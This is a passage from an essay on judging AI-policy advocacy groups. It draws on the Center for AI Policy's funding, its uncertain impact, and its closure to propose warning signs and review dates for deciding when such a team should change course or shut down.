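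Others defended the funders. One commenter argued that when every major funder has passed on a group, there is usually a reason, which critics often can't state publicly, so a small donor should be wary of stepping in. Some readers pointed to the early departure of CAIP's co-founder, while others thought funders had read too much into one person's loss of confidence. Williams says that CAIP hired too quickly, put people in jobs that didn't suit them and never settled on a clear direction. He says "we don't really know" whether CAIP's work made a difference, but nobody he consulted thought it had done more harm than good.

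CAIP had passed no law after two years, but given what Baumgartner and colleagues found, that is very weak evidence against it. Its 406 meetings are weak evidence in its favour. The accepted edits are better evidence, but the offices would need to confirm them. The funders may well have had good private information, and lobbying does depend on reputation, which a points system captures badly. Still, if both sides had agreed on a page of predictions in 2023, they could have argued about those instead of impressions. A few months after CAIP ran out of money, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced a bill for compulsory testing of advanced AI. This could mean that CAIP's meetings had helped make the bill possible, or that Congress didn't need CAIP.

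### When to change course or stop

A team should decide what would count as failure before it hires staff whose jobs it will want to protect. One warning sign is support from a single party. Green-Lowe, who wanted every bill to have sponsors from both parties, thought advocates had been careless to press for President Biden's executive order, since no Republican had put their name to it. One party may be enough in a state where it has held power for decades, but a federal measure has to last even if the other party wins the next election.

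Meetings that lead to nothing are another sign, and a team can work out how many are too many. If a good programme gets some useful action from one first meeting in ten, the chance of 30 meetings in a row producing none is

0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%.

After 30 such meetings, the team should change its request, its targets or the person doing the talking, but it should be slower to abandon the cause. In 2025 CAIP found that congressional staff responded to the idea of a ban on superintelligence with blank stares and quickly ended the meeting. But by September 2026 members of Congress had introduced a bill to ban it.

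Advances in AI sometimes make a proposal outdated, as they did with compute thresholds. A team should therefore check its proposal against the latest models and incidents every six months. A team that has spent three years promoting one threshold will find it hard to admit that the threshold no longer works.

The most serious warning sign is that offices a team has briefed start citing AI's power as a reason to build it faster. If this happens, the team should stop giving that briefing at once, even if its other measures of success look good.

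Someone whose salary doesn't depend on the answer should review these signs on a fixed date. If the team closes, some of its work can still help a successor. Before CAIP shut, Williams put together its internal documents for anyone who wanted to start one. A list of the offices that had asked for help and the team's failed predictions would be at least as useful.
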